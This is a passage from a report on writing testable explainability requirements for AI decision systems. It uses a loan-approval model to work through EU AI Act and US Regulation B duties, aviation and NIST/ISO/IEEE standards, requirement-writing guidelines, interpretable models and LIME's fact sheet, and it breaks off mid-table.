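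The documentation rules come closest to requiring a measurement. Article 11 requires providers to write the technical documentation before they put a system on the market and to keep it up to date, though small firms may use a simplified form. Under Annex IV, it must include the general logic of the system, the main design choices and their rationale, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. It must also include test reports, signed and dated by the people responsible, and the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other relevant requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 is one of those requirements, so an auditor could expect to find some measure of whether deployers can interpret the output. Annex IV doesn't name a metric or set a threshold for this, so the auditor can establish that a test took place but has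 no official pass mark for the result.

Article 86 gives the applicant a direct claim against the lender. The applicant must consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so an approved applicant will rarely have a claim. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the GDPR covers refusals that a model makes alone, so Article 86 matters more where a loan officer decides based on the model's output. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right will probably have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

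### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

Most of the duties on providers do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 11, 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The original date for credit scoring was 2 August 2026. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

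Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But it may have little effect for now. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed duties begin only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a lender that already uses its model, until the model is significantly redesigned. An applicant could reply that a right that applies from August 2026 must have some use before December 2027. The text does not resolve this conflict, and until a court does, an applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

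Providers were supposed to learn the technical details from *harmonised standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a draft if the preceding consultation is positive. The first major result is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows it as published, but shows the parts on transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) as still under development. After publication, a standard still has to be listed, and the Commission reviews it first, according to its *General FAQ*.

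The drafts are unlikely to give a lender a fidelity threshold. In its entry for *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), Serbia's standards institute says that the draft on human oversight, which provides terms, concepts, requirements and guidance, is "not specific to any particular sector". A threshold that suited credit scoring would probably not suit medical imaging. If no harmonised standard is available, Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail how it met the requirements by other means, so the provider has to choose and defend its own tests.

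### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. This requirement long predates the common use of machine learning. The statement must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* quotes the rule. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders must also keep a copy of the statement, for 25 months in the case of consumer loans.

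The CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders owe specific reasons even if their algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. A lender that cannot identify the reasons therefore cannot lawfully use the model for refusals. In a footnote, the circular warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that lenders may not pick reasons from the agency's sample form if those reasons fail to describe what the model used.

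The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. This removed the agency's official interpretation of how the law applies to complex models, but the Act and Regulation B still apply. They require lenders to give specific reasons, and neither contains an exception for models that are hard to explain.

The official commentary on Regulation B is more precise than any of the European texts. It says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

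This calculation suits a scorecard that adds up points for each factor. The loan model has no points to compare, because the effect of debt depends on income and history, so a lender would need a substitute such as SHAP. If all eight profiles are equally common, SHAP gives the applicant with a stable income, high debt and a short history −0.29 each for debt and history and +0.21 for income. The lender would report high debt and a short history, which are specific and accurate reasons. But the commentary doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so the applicant would not learn, as they would from the European letter above, that improving either one would have been enough.

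Relying on SHAP scores can also lead a lender to give a false reason in the letter. An applicant with an unstable income, low debt and a short history receives −0.42 for income, −0.04 for history and +0.08 for debt. If the lender's software turns every negative score into a reason, the letter will list the short history. But the loan model does not use history when debt is low, so a long history could not have helped this applicant, even if their income had been stable. Reporting only the largest negative score would avoid the mistake here, but it would omit a reason if two factors mattered equally, as in the previous example. Regulation B requires lenders to give the *principal* reasons but sets no score threshold for what counts as principal.

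### Aviation

Burkart and Huber chose aircraft collision avoidance as their example of a system that works without explanations. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, nevertheless expects developers to provide for explainability when a safety-related system contains machine learning. The general part of EASA's guidance introduces AI explainability as one of the novel concepts for data-driven AI, along with "learning assurance", which covers the evidence that developers trained a model properly. The guidance then sets objectives for the *applicant*, the company that seeks approval. Three of the explainability objectives, slightly shortened, are:

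- The applicant should design the system with the ability to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on actual measurements or on a quantified level of uncertainty.
- The applicant should design the system with the ability to monitor that its inputs are within the specified operational boundaries, in both range and distribution, and to indicate this to users.
- The applicant should ensure that the system presents explanations to the end user in a clear and unambiguous form.

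An engineer can run a pass-or-fail test of the objective on inputs by feeding the system an input from outside the boundaries the applicant has specified and seeing whether the warning appears. Checking a confidence figure requires measuring accuracy, since outputs with a stated confidence of 90% should be correct about nine times in ten. Pilots or controllers would have to judge whether an explanation is clear. The first two objectives also show how broadly EASA uses "explainability". A pilot who is warned that an input is unlike the training data knows when to distrust the output, but not why the system produced it.

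The guidance is not binding law. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that on 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and acceptable ways to comply. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal covers explainability and classifies systems by how much authority they have, and that a second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation rules. Until then, the specifications have no direct link to the rules for approving aircraft and equipment.

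The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. It obliges the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, and the Digital Omnibus extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the transparency requirement of Article 13 as set out in aviation rules.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a French white paper written by contributors from research and from industries such as aerospace and rail, lists explainability among the main challenges for certification, along with robustness and verifiability. Certification of conventional software relies on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Engineers can't do this for a neural network, because no particular weight implements a requirement such as "detect the runway". An explanation could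 replace part of the missing trace, but only if the engineers have separate evidence that the explanation is correct.

### NIST, ISO and IEEE

Standards bodies outside aviation have published voluntary documents that a buyer can write into a contract. In 2021, the US standards agency NIST published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312). Under these principles, a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs (*explanation*), and its intended audience should be able to understand them (*meaningful*). The reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (*explanation accuracy*). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output (*knowledge limits*).

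NIST deliberately separates its four principles. A lender that attached a randomly chosen reason to every refusal would satisfy the explanation principle and, if the reasons were easy to read, the meaningful principle, but it would fail the explanation accuracy principle. NIST does not set a metric or threshold for accuracy, so the parties to a contract that cites only the four principles still have to agree on a test.

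ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives and offers guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. Engineers can use it to find a suitable method, much as they would use the Explainability Fact Sheets. It leaves the choice of method open and sets no minimum standard for the resulting explanations.

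IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, contains pass-or-fail tests in which an assessor checks whether a required feature is present. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and the agencies that certify safety. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. A higher level requires a function that briefly explains the system's latest action on request, and the next requires a function that tells users what the system would do in a situation they describe.

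In the loan system, an applicant could use such a function to ask whether the lender would approve them if their debt were low. The assessor can confirm that the function exists and responds, but a system could pass this check and still give wrong answers. The lender's contract would need a second requirement, for example that every answer match the model's output for the same input.

### Can these texts be enforced without metrics?

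Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that regulators need reliable metrics for explanations. They write that auditors currently have to accept any explanation because there is no agreed way to measure its quality, and that explainability could become "a mere regulatory formality". They don't think existing metrics solve this, since testers can change the results by adjusting the settings. They want researchers, industry and regulators to develop core benchmarks for properties such as fidelity and robustness, with additional metrics for each sector and safeguards against manipulation.

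Annex IV supports part of their case, because it requires providers to document metrics but lets them choose which ones. A provider could report that the crude income-only surrogate agrees with its loan model on 97% of applications, and without an agreed metric, an auditor would have little basis for rejecting this figure.

The main objection is that the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest decisions, and a score doesn't help them do this. The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot state their view or challenge a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. CK needed to know which of her data had counted and what would have changed the result, and learning that her explanation had a fidelity of 0.97 would not have helped her. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly says that explanations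 under Article 86 of the AI Act must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Seth and Sankarapu themselves discuss critics who consider universal metrics unrealistic, since hospitals and financial auditors need different things, and others who stress expert judgement. They see a combination of core metrics, sector-specific metrics and human judgement as a possible compromise.

The objection is right about what an applicant should receive, but people can contest a decision effectively only if the stated reasons are true. CK's case came to light partly because the explanation contradicted the outcome. The agency's information suggested very good credit, but the operator had refused her. A false reason that fits the outcome is much harder to notice. If a lender wrongly tells the applicant with an unstable income, low debt and a short credit history that the history was the problem,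 the applicant may spend years building a longer one and then be refused again.

An authority with access to the model can detect this error without any metric by changing the applicant's history from short to long, running the model again and seeing that the result is still a refusal. Any letter that states what would have changed the decision can be tested this way, which is a practical argument for the kind of explanation the Court suggested. A claim about the "principal reasons" or the "main elements" of a decision is harder to check, because two reasonable methods can rank the same factors differently and no single run of the model shows which ranking is correct. Seth and Sankarapu have a point about this difficulty and about scale. A regulator that supervises a million refusal letters can check only a sample, so it has to decide how many false letters to tolerate, and neither EU law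 nor Regulation B sets a number.

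## How is an explainability requirement written so that it can be tested?

Where the law sets no number, the parties to a contract have to choose one. Suppose a bank orders the loan model from a supplier, and the contract includes the requirement "The loan model shall be explainable." No test result could show that the model fails this requirement. If applicants do not understand their letters, the supplier can reply that the explanations are for auditors. If auditors complain about a list of SHAP scores, the supplier can reply that SHAP is a recognised explanation method. Even a model without any explanation tool would pass, because an expert with enough time might work out what it does.

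*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, 2018), the international standard on writing requirements, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need with its constraints and conditions. A condition is a measurable attribute that indicates when the requirement applies. The bank's sentence expresses a need but gives no constraints or conditions.

The standard also describes two checks that a bank can make on the text of a requirement before anyone builds the system. *Requirements verification* confirms that the requirement is well-formed. *Requirements validation* confirms that it defines the system the stakeholders intended, which a well-formed requirement can fail to do.

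### Rewriting the loan requirement

The bank can begin by naming the audience: *The loan system shall be explainable to refused applicants.* Explaining the system only to auditors would no longer be enough. The requirement also now refers to the system instead of the model, because applicants read a letter and never see the model. But it still gives no criterion that a test could show the system fails to meet.

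An explainability requirement can be tested if it specifies what triggers an explanation: *Within one working day of every refusal, the loan system shall send the applicant an explanation.* A tester can compare the list of refusals with the list of letters. However, a letter containing only "our model found the risk too high" would pass this test.

Next, the contract has to specify the content by asking for *every* smallest set of changes that would have led to approval. If it asked for only one, a letter could name a long credit history and leave out lower debt. The contract also has to define "smallest", for example as a set of changes of which no part would have been enough on its own.

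The last step is to add a threshold and a test, which could give the bank the four requirements below. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any law, standard or study.

| Requirement | Audience | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one working day of every refusal, the loan system shall send the applicant a letter of explanation. | Refused applicants | Every refusal in a month | Compare the log of refusals with the log of letters |
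| The letter shall list every smallest set of changes to income, debt and credit history that would have led to approval. | Refused applicants | No wrong or missing entry in 1,000 randomly chosen letters | Change the application, run the model again and compare the results with the letter |
| After one reading of the letter, applicants shall pick out, from four changes, the only one that would have led to approval. | Refused applicants | At least 80 of 100 | Questionnaire |
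| When a loan officer enters a changed application, the loan system shall display the decision that the model makes on it. | Loan officers | All eight applicant profiles | Run the model on each profile and compare |

For the loan model, a tester can write out the correct letters in advance. The model refuses five of the eight profiles, and the five letters contain seven entries in total. For example, an applicant with an unstable income and low debt should get a letter with one entry, a stable income. A letter that cites this applicant's short history would fail. The bank has to keep the version of the model that made the decision so that the tester can repeat the test months later.

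With thirty yes-or-no features, checking every possible set of changes would take about a billion runs of the model per letter. The supplier might therefore ask to limit the list to sets of at most two changes, which takes 465 runs. The contract would then have to specify what the letter should contain when an applicant needs more than two changes.

INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, recommends that each requirement state a single capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor. If one requirement covered both the delivery and the content of an explanation letter, a late letter and a false one would fail the same requirement, although the supplier would need to fix different problems.

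The University of Houston-Clear Lake course page *Requirements Verification and Validation Activities* advises that qualitative requirements contain specific values that the customer has given or agreed to. To choose these values, NASA suggests asking what the worst thing is that could happen if the tolerance were doubled or tripled. If a tester finds no error in 1,000 randomly chosen letters, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all letters are false. For a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year, that could still mean almost 300 false letters. Tripling the tolerance would allow almost 900 and save only computer time, so the bank has little reason to accept it.

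If exactly 80 of 100 tested applicants choose correctly, the true share among all refused applicants could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. The contract should therefore specify whether the 80% threshold applies to the people tested or to all refused applicants. A supplier who has to prove it for all refused applicants needs a better result or a larger sample.

### A guideline for the wording

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi and colleagues at Leibniz University Hannover developed a general guideline for writing explainability requirements. They screened 70 papers and kept eight sources, with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 as a central reference. They also interviewed three software developers, who complained about unclear phrasing, missing detail and requirements that were hard to verify. The interviews confirmed many of the properties from the literature but added no new ones.

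This produced 24 candidate properties of a well-written requirement. The researchers dropped simplicity and level of detail because they overlapped with other properties, and changeability because it mainly concerns how teams manage documents. In an online survey, which 20 of 34 practitioners completed, participants rated the remaining 21 for usefulness and picked the five most and five least important. Most ratings were high, so the researchers ranked the properties mainly by the top-five choices. They then checked the shortlist against the standard and the interviews and settled on ten.

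Clarity, understandability, readability, structuredness and terminological clarity mostly make a requirement easier to read. The other five matter more for testing:

- Unambiguity: the text allows only one interpretation and avoids words such as "fast" or "intuitive".
- Verifiability: it gives measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages.
- Singularity: it describes exactly one aspect or condition.
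- Objectivity: it contains no subjective judgements, such as "good" or "attractive".
- Completeness: it states the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of the guideline, although practitioners chose it for their top five more often than most other properties. Assessing correctness requires knowing what the stakeholders need, which the text alone does not provide. For example, *With every refusal letter, the loan system shall print the applicant's postcode in the top right corner* has all ten properties but does not explain the refusal. In the standard's terms, the guideline helps with requirements verification but leaves requirements validation to people.

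They excluded audience orientation for the same reason, though it is less convincing here. A reader can't tell from the text whether a requirement names the right audience, but can easily see whether it names one at all. The guideline's completeness instruction doesn't mention the recipient, so a writer could follow it exactly and still leave the supplier free to choose the audience.

### Two small evaluations

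Obaidi and colleagues built the guideline into a web tool that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. The tool drafts a requirement from a description of what a user wants explained, scores the draft on each property and suggests corrections. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. The difference was barely statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.049). Everyone wrote by hand first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

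Eighteen software developers then rated the handwritten and tool-supported versions on a scale from −3 to +3. The median rating for whether a version would help them implement the requirement was 1.5 for the handwritten versions and 2 for the tool-supported ones. For the quality of the wording, both medians were 1. The ratings did not differ significantly on either question, but a sample of 18 could easily miss a moderate difference. The practitioners used the guideline even when they wrote by hand, so the two studies test only the tool and provide no evidence that the guideline itself improves requirements.

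The two tool-supported requirements with the lowest ratings are good examples of untestable wording. ER 11 required explanations that would make the interface of a mathematics app "easier to understand", with tooltips and clear error messages among the suggestions. It did not specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check the result. A single tooltip anywhere in the app would arguably satisfy it. A testable version might be: *When a user holds a finger on an icon for one second, the app shall display the icon's function.* This version assumes that the icons were the problem, which only the user who complained could confirm.

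ER 17 was a requirement for "error-free quantity information for juices in the shopping list", with a note that developers could follow the iOS version because it seemed more advanced. A tester can't check the opinion that one version is more advanced, and wrong quantities need to be corrected rather than explained. Correction and explanation could be confused in lending too. If an applicant's file shows the wrong income, the bank needs to correct it, and a faithful explanation of the refusal would only help the applicant discover the error.

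The developers gave even these requirements slightly positive ratings, with a median of 1 for the implementability of ER 11 and 0.5 for the quality of ER 17. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a requirement can be tested.

The guideline's advice should also apply to supervised models, since most of it comes from general rules for requirements. The measured results are less applicable, because the explanation needs came from app reviews and the two published examples concern an interface and a shopping list, not a prediction. Someone who writes a requirement for a lending model also has to choose a fidelity measure, a sample and a threshold. That takes far longer than two minutes, so a tool that saves 26 seconds on the wording would make little difference.

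### Breaking down a broad goal

A guideline for wording helps only after someone has decided what to require. Leue and colleagues start from a template, R0: a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to a particular matter. For the bank, the group could be refused applicants, the context a letter after the decision, and the matter the reasons for the refusal. They then list nine more specific requirements:

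- Producibility (R1): the system has the means to produce an explanation.
- Understandability (R2): the explanation contributes to the understanding of any representative of the group.
- Presentation (R3) and content (R4): the group can comprehend the form of the explanation and interpret its meaning.
- Correctness (R5): the explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context.
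- Goodness (R6): the explanation is correct and measurably helps people understand.
- Timing (R7) and scope (R8): the system can adapt when it explains and whether it gives local or global information.
- Modelability (R9): engineers can model the recipient, the context, the system and the explanation.

Leue and colleagues illustrate the list with a traffic management system at a city junction. Alice is riding to work in a self-driving car, and the system notifies her, before she notices any problem, that construction work has made another route faster. Bob is driving an emergency vehicle to the hospital and can't see from a distance what is happening at the junction. He asks for a fast and safe way through, and the system sends a route to his navigation device, with live images so that he can check it. The two cases differ in timing and presentation, and Bob's safety depends on a correct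 answer. They report that the cases confirm their requirements, but they devised both cases themselves, so the cases illustrate the requirements more than they test them.

A bank can use the list to see which topics its contract should cover, but most entries need more work before anyone can test them. R6 requires a measurable benefit without specifying a measure or an amount. Read literally, R2 fails if even one applicant learns nothing from the letter, so the threshold of 80 in 100 deliberately relaxes the requirement.

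R5 is the most demanding. Leue and colleagues consider it achievable because engineers design systems from models, and those models can supply correct explanations. This may hold for a traffic controller with a precise specification, but a neural network trained on past loans has no separate specification of how it should decide each case. The bank can still derive a correct counterfactual by running the network. A LIME formula would not meet R5 because it only approximates the network.

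Leue and colleagues also include correctness and a measurable contribution to understanding in their definition of an explanation. Under this definition, an incorrect letter does not count as an explanation at all. If a contract adopted it, the words "shall send an explanation" would require much more of the supplier, but nobody could tell whether the supplier had sent one until all the tests were complete. Separate requirements for delivery, content and comprehension avoid this problem.

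*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) addresses even broader goals, such as trust, fairness and accountability, and classifies each in three ways. The *target* is what has to change to meet the goal: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people or the institution. The *functional role* is the goal's purpose, such as providing knowledge, guiding action or preventing harm. The *mode of justification* is the kind of reason behind the goal: a measurable fact, the goal's usefulness for something else, an ethical value or a higher-order norm such as the law.

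The target is the most useful of the three for writing requirements. For example, the target of fairness is primarily the lending model, so the bank needs a separate requirement for the model, such as a limit on the difference in approval rates between groups. This is consistent with Langer and colleagues' distinction between substantial and epistemic satisfaction.

After the classification, the framework has three steps. Experts first draw a graph of how the goals depend on one another. They then assess whether each goal has a clear definition, a formal expression, an algorithm that achieves it and a metric. Finally, they turn the gaps into research tasks. In one of the team's two examples, an auditor must approve an AI system before it goes on the market, and the goals are legal compliance and informed consent. The team finds that faithfulness can be formalised and evaluated, but that researchers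 have hardly explored how explanations could demonstrate most properties of the system itself, with fairness as a notable exception.

The framework is meant to produce tasks that researchers can benchmark, but the tasks in its two examples are closer to research programmes, such as defining and validating criteria for effective explanations in audits. None of the tasks comes with a dataset or a pass mark. The team acknowledges that the graphs depend on expert judgement, that other experts could draw them differently and that the framework lacks large-scale validation. In the general instructions, the team says that goals for explanations generally presuppose goals for the system, but in both examples it puts goals for explanations first. A bank can use the framework to find out which goals its explanations cannot meet alone, but the bank still has to write the tests itself.

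### What practitioners report about measurement

In a survey of practitioners, *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), about 38% named explainability as a non-functional requirement that plays a major role in their projects, and about 70% named data quality. About 11% said their projects had not considered non-functional requirements. About a third said selecting metrics was among the most difficult activities in defining requirements, but twice as many named managing customers' expectations.

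Research offers limited help to people writing these requirements. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 43 studies and found that most of the empirical work was on self-driving vehicles and data requirements, and that explainability needed more research. A later review, *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024), still lists specifying quality requirements and validating explanations among the topics for future work.

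*How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) draws on a review of 79 papers and interviews with 19 practitioners. It recommends six activities: defining a vision, analysing stakeholders, analysing the back end, weighing trade-offs, designing the explanations and evaluating them. The practitioners considered these activities feasible, but planned them for a fictitious maker of self-driving cars, so the study does not show how well the process works in a real project.

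Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023), in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, asked more directly about measurement. They interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed others, of whom about 25 to 30 answered most of the relevant questions. Accuracy has standard measures, but participants found explainability and fairness hard to quantify. When asked how they recorded their measurements, interviewees mentioned checklists, interviews, scripts and traceability tools, and several struggled to answer. In the survey, 22 of 29 respondents (76%) had had difficulty defining non-functional requirements in at least some of their machine learning projects.

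The participants also disagreed about what such requirements apply to. Eight of the ten interviewees said that practitioners define them for the model, whereas 21 of the 29 survey respondents (72%) define them for the whole system. The bank's choice between the two determines what the supplier has to deliver. A requirement for the loan model covers the decisions and perhaps the SHAP scores, but not the letter that the applicant reads, which is part of the system.

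Participants also reported that they lacked baselines for their measurements. The bank's threshold of 80 correct answers has this problem, because applicants may guess the right change without reading the letter. The bank can create a baseline by asking the same question of 100 refused applicants who have received only the decision. A score of 80 is strong evidence that the letter helps if 30 of them choose correctly, but little evidence if 75 do. The requirement could therefore include a minimum difference between the two groups as well as a minimum score.

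## How far do models and explanation tools meet the requirements?

A bank with a list of testable requirements can choose either an interpretable model or a black box with software that explains it. An interpretable model needs no fidelity test, but the bank still has to check whether it is accurate enough and whether people can understand it.

### Interpretable models and their accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because an explanation that did could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and in medicine, criminal justice or lending, those errors can harm people.

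This is a strong argument against surrogates such as LIME's formula, but a weaker one against counterfactuals. A letter stating that low debt would have led to approval describes only a small part of the model's behaviour, but does so without approximating it.

Rudin also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, but only for data with meaningful features, such as court or loan records. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to rate the risk of reoffending, can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a model of three rules, which predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

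A broader comparison by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), supports this. It tested seven kinds of generalised additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can study one curve at a time. These benchmarks don't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose, but the lender can find out by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing their errors on loans left out of training.

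A lender could write the loan model as a scorecard that gives two points for a stable income, one for low debt and one for a long credit history, and approve applicants who score at least three. The scorecard makes the same eight decisions as the original rule. It also provides the points that the commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing.

The usual reply is that a model from an interpretable family may still explain nothing. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 paths. A loan officer can follow one path to find the reasons for a refusal, but cannot keep all 1,024 in mind to predict the next decision. Obscure features can make even a small model hard to understand. Sokol and Flach contrast an explanation that uses a room's temperature with one that uses a squared sum of its temperature and height. They suggest giving people a list of the transformations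 or explaining with examples instead. Switching to a post-hoc tool does not solve this problem, because a SHAP score for an obscure feature is as hard to understand as a rule that contains it.

### A testable criterion for inherent explainability

Researchers have mostly called regressions and decision trees explainable by convention. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, December 2025) proposed a test instead. The test applies to a model's computational graph, a diagram in which each node is an input or an operation and each arrow carries a value from one node to the next. Whoever claims that the model is explainable divides the graph into parts and attaches an *annotation* to each, consisting of a hypothesis about what the part does and evidence for that hypothesis. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing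 what changes.

Further annotations explain how the parts combine, and the final one covers the whole model. A model passes if every node belongs to an annotated part (*structural coverage*) and every combination has its own annotation (*compositional coverage*). The loan model's decision tree has four paths, so it needs four annotations for its parts, such as "a stable income, high debt and a short history lead to refusal". A fifth annotation states that every applicant follows exactly one path.

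By this standard, a list of SHAP scores can only serve as evidence for a claim about how the model behaves. It is not an explanation, because it contains no such claim.

Merry and colleagues tried the test on several kinds of model. A regression with five features passes, since its final annotation can be that five named contributions add up. With 10,000 features, someone can still annotate every coefficient, and the final annotation, that all 10,000 contributions add up, is still true, but the reader learns from it only that the model is linear. Merry and colleagues conclude that such a model is explainable only if its features fall into meaningful groups, such as demographics and laboratory values, which an author can explain one at a time.

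They are less strict with decision trees. They accept "exactly one path matches any input" as a simple and comprehensible account of how the paths combine, but this is true of every tree, including one with 1,024 paths. Their reasoning about regression implies that a large tree should also need meaningful groups of paths.

Merry and colleagues' example of a model that fails their criterion is a small, dense neural network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. It has 336 connections and therefore about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, far too many to search for meaningful parts. That number alone is weak evidence, because a regression with 336 features has just as many subsets and its parts are obvious. A better argument is that every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so nothing in the structure indicates where one part ends and another begins. Merry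 and colleagues stress that their criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. Their conclusion that dense networks are not inherently explainable therefore does not follow from the criterion.

The most detailed trial was on PREDICT, a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. Its developers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients, and it has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. Merry and colleagues wrote 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. For example, they wrote that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. Because the model includes interactions of age with diabetes and with blood pressure, this figure can hold only for a reference patient, here someone without diabetes and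 with average blood pressure.

A generative AI tool drafted the annotations, and Merry and colleagues checked them against the original publications. They wrote for researchers who know predictive models, and they count a reader's acceptance of the case study as a form of verification. They report no test with doctors or patients. PREDICT is also an easy case, since few people would doubt that a regression with 12 predictors is interpretable.

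A bank could use the criterion in a contract. An auditor can verify structural coverage by going through the nodes, and check the evidence for each hypothesis by proof or measurement. Finding out whether loan officers understand the hypotheses requires a test with people. Merry and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not assess whether an explanation is useful, and that the annotations take a lot of time to write and verify, with no software to help yet.

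### LIME and its fact sheet

If the bank chooses a black box instead, LIME is one of the most common tools for explaining it. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a review of its variants. For a table of data such as loan applications, the algorithm works as follows:

1. LIME turns the application into simple features, usually one per column, and by default sorts numbers such as income into ranges.
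2. It creates variations of the application. For each one, a row of ones and zeros records which features keep the applicant's value (1) and which get a new value (0).
3. It runs the black box on every variation and records the output.
4. It gives each variation the weight exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the variation's row and a row of ones, so D² is the number of features that changed. The *kernel width* σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
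5. It fits the linear formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences from the black box's outputs, and displays the coefficients as scores.

The earlier calculation for the loan model halved a profile's weight for each feature that differed, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2.

Sokol and Flach published a completed fact sheet for LIME along with their list. These entries matter most for a buyer:

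| Item | Entry for LIME |
|---|---|
| Applicable model class (F6) | Any model, but a classifier must output probabilities |
| Soundness (U1) | Measure the error near the case, near the closest decision boundary and on the whole dataset |
| Completeness (U2) | Explanations do not generalise beyond the case |
| Actionability (U5) | Scores show importance but not how much to change |
| Personalisation (U10) | Not possible |
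| Information leakage (S1) | None, except possibly through the ranges |
| Explanation invariance (S3) | May be unstable; nobody has studied consistency |
| Explanation quality (S4) | Ignores the model's confidence and the distribution of the training data |
| Validation (V1, V2) | Three user studies and three simulated experiments |

The sheet helps a buyer rule out LIME. A bank that wants letters with concrete advice can reject it after reading the actionability entry, and one that wants a warning about doubtful predictions can reject it after reading the explanation quality entry. The soundness entry is less decisive because it lists an error measure and three places to apply it but gives no values, since these depend on the model and the data.

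The entry on leakage is too optimistic. Sokol and Flach reason that LIME reveals only the coefficients of its own local formula, but that formula imitates the black box. If the black box is a linear scorecard, LIME's coefficients can come close to the scorecard's secret weights. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that local explanations can leak the model's behaviour near the explained case.

LIME's creators tested it with people and in simulations, but later studies found unstable scores and poor locality. Sokol and Flach believe a list of requirements like theirs could have prevented some of these problems.

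### How LIME loses fidelity and stability

The kernel width alone can change what LIME reports. For the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short credit history, different widths produce these scores, with all eight profiles included:

| Kernel width σ | Weight after one change | Stable income | Low debt | Long history | Formula's output for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
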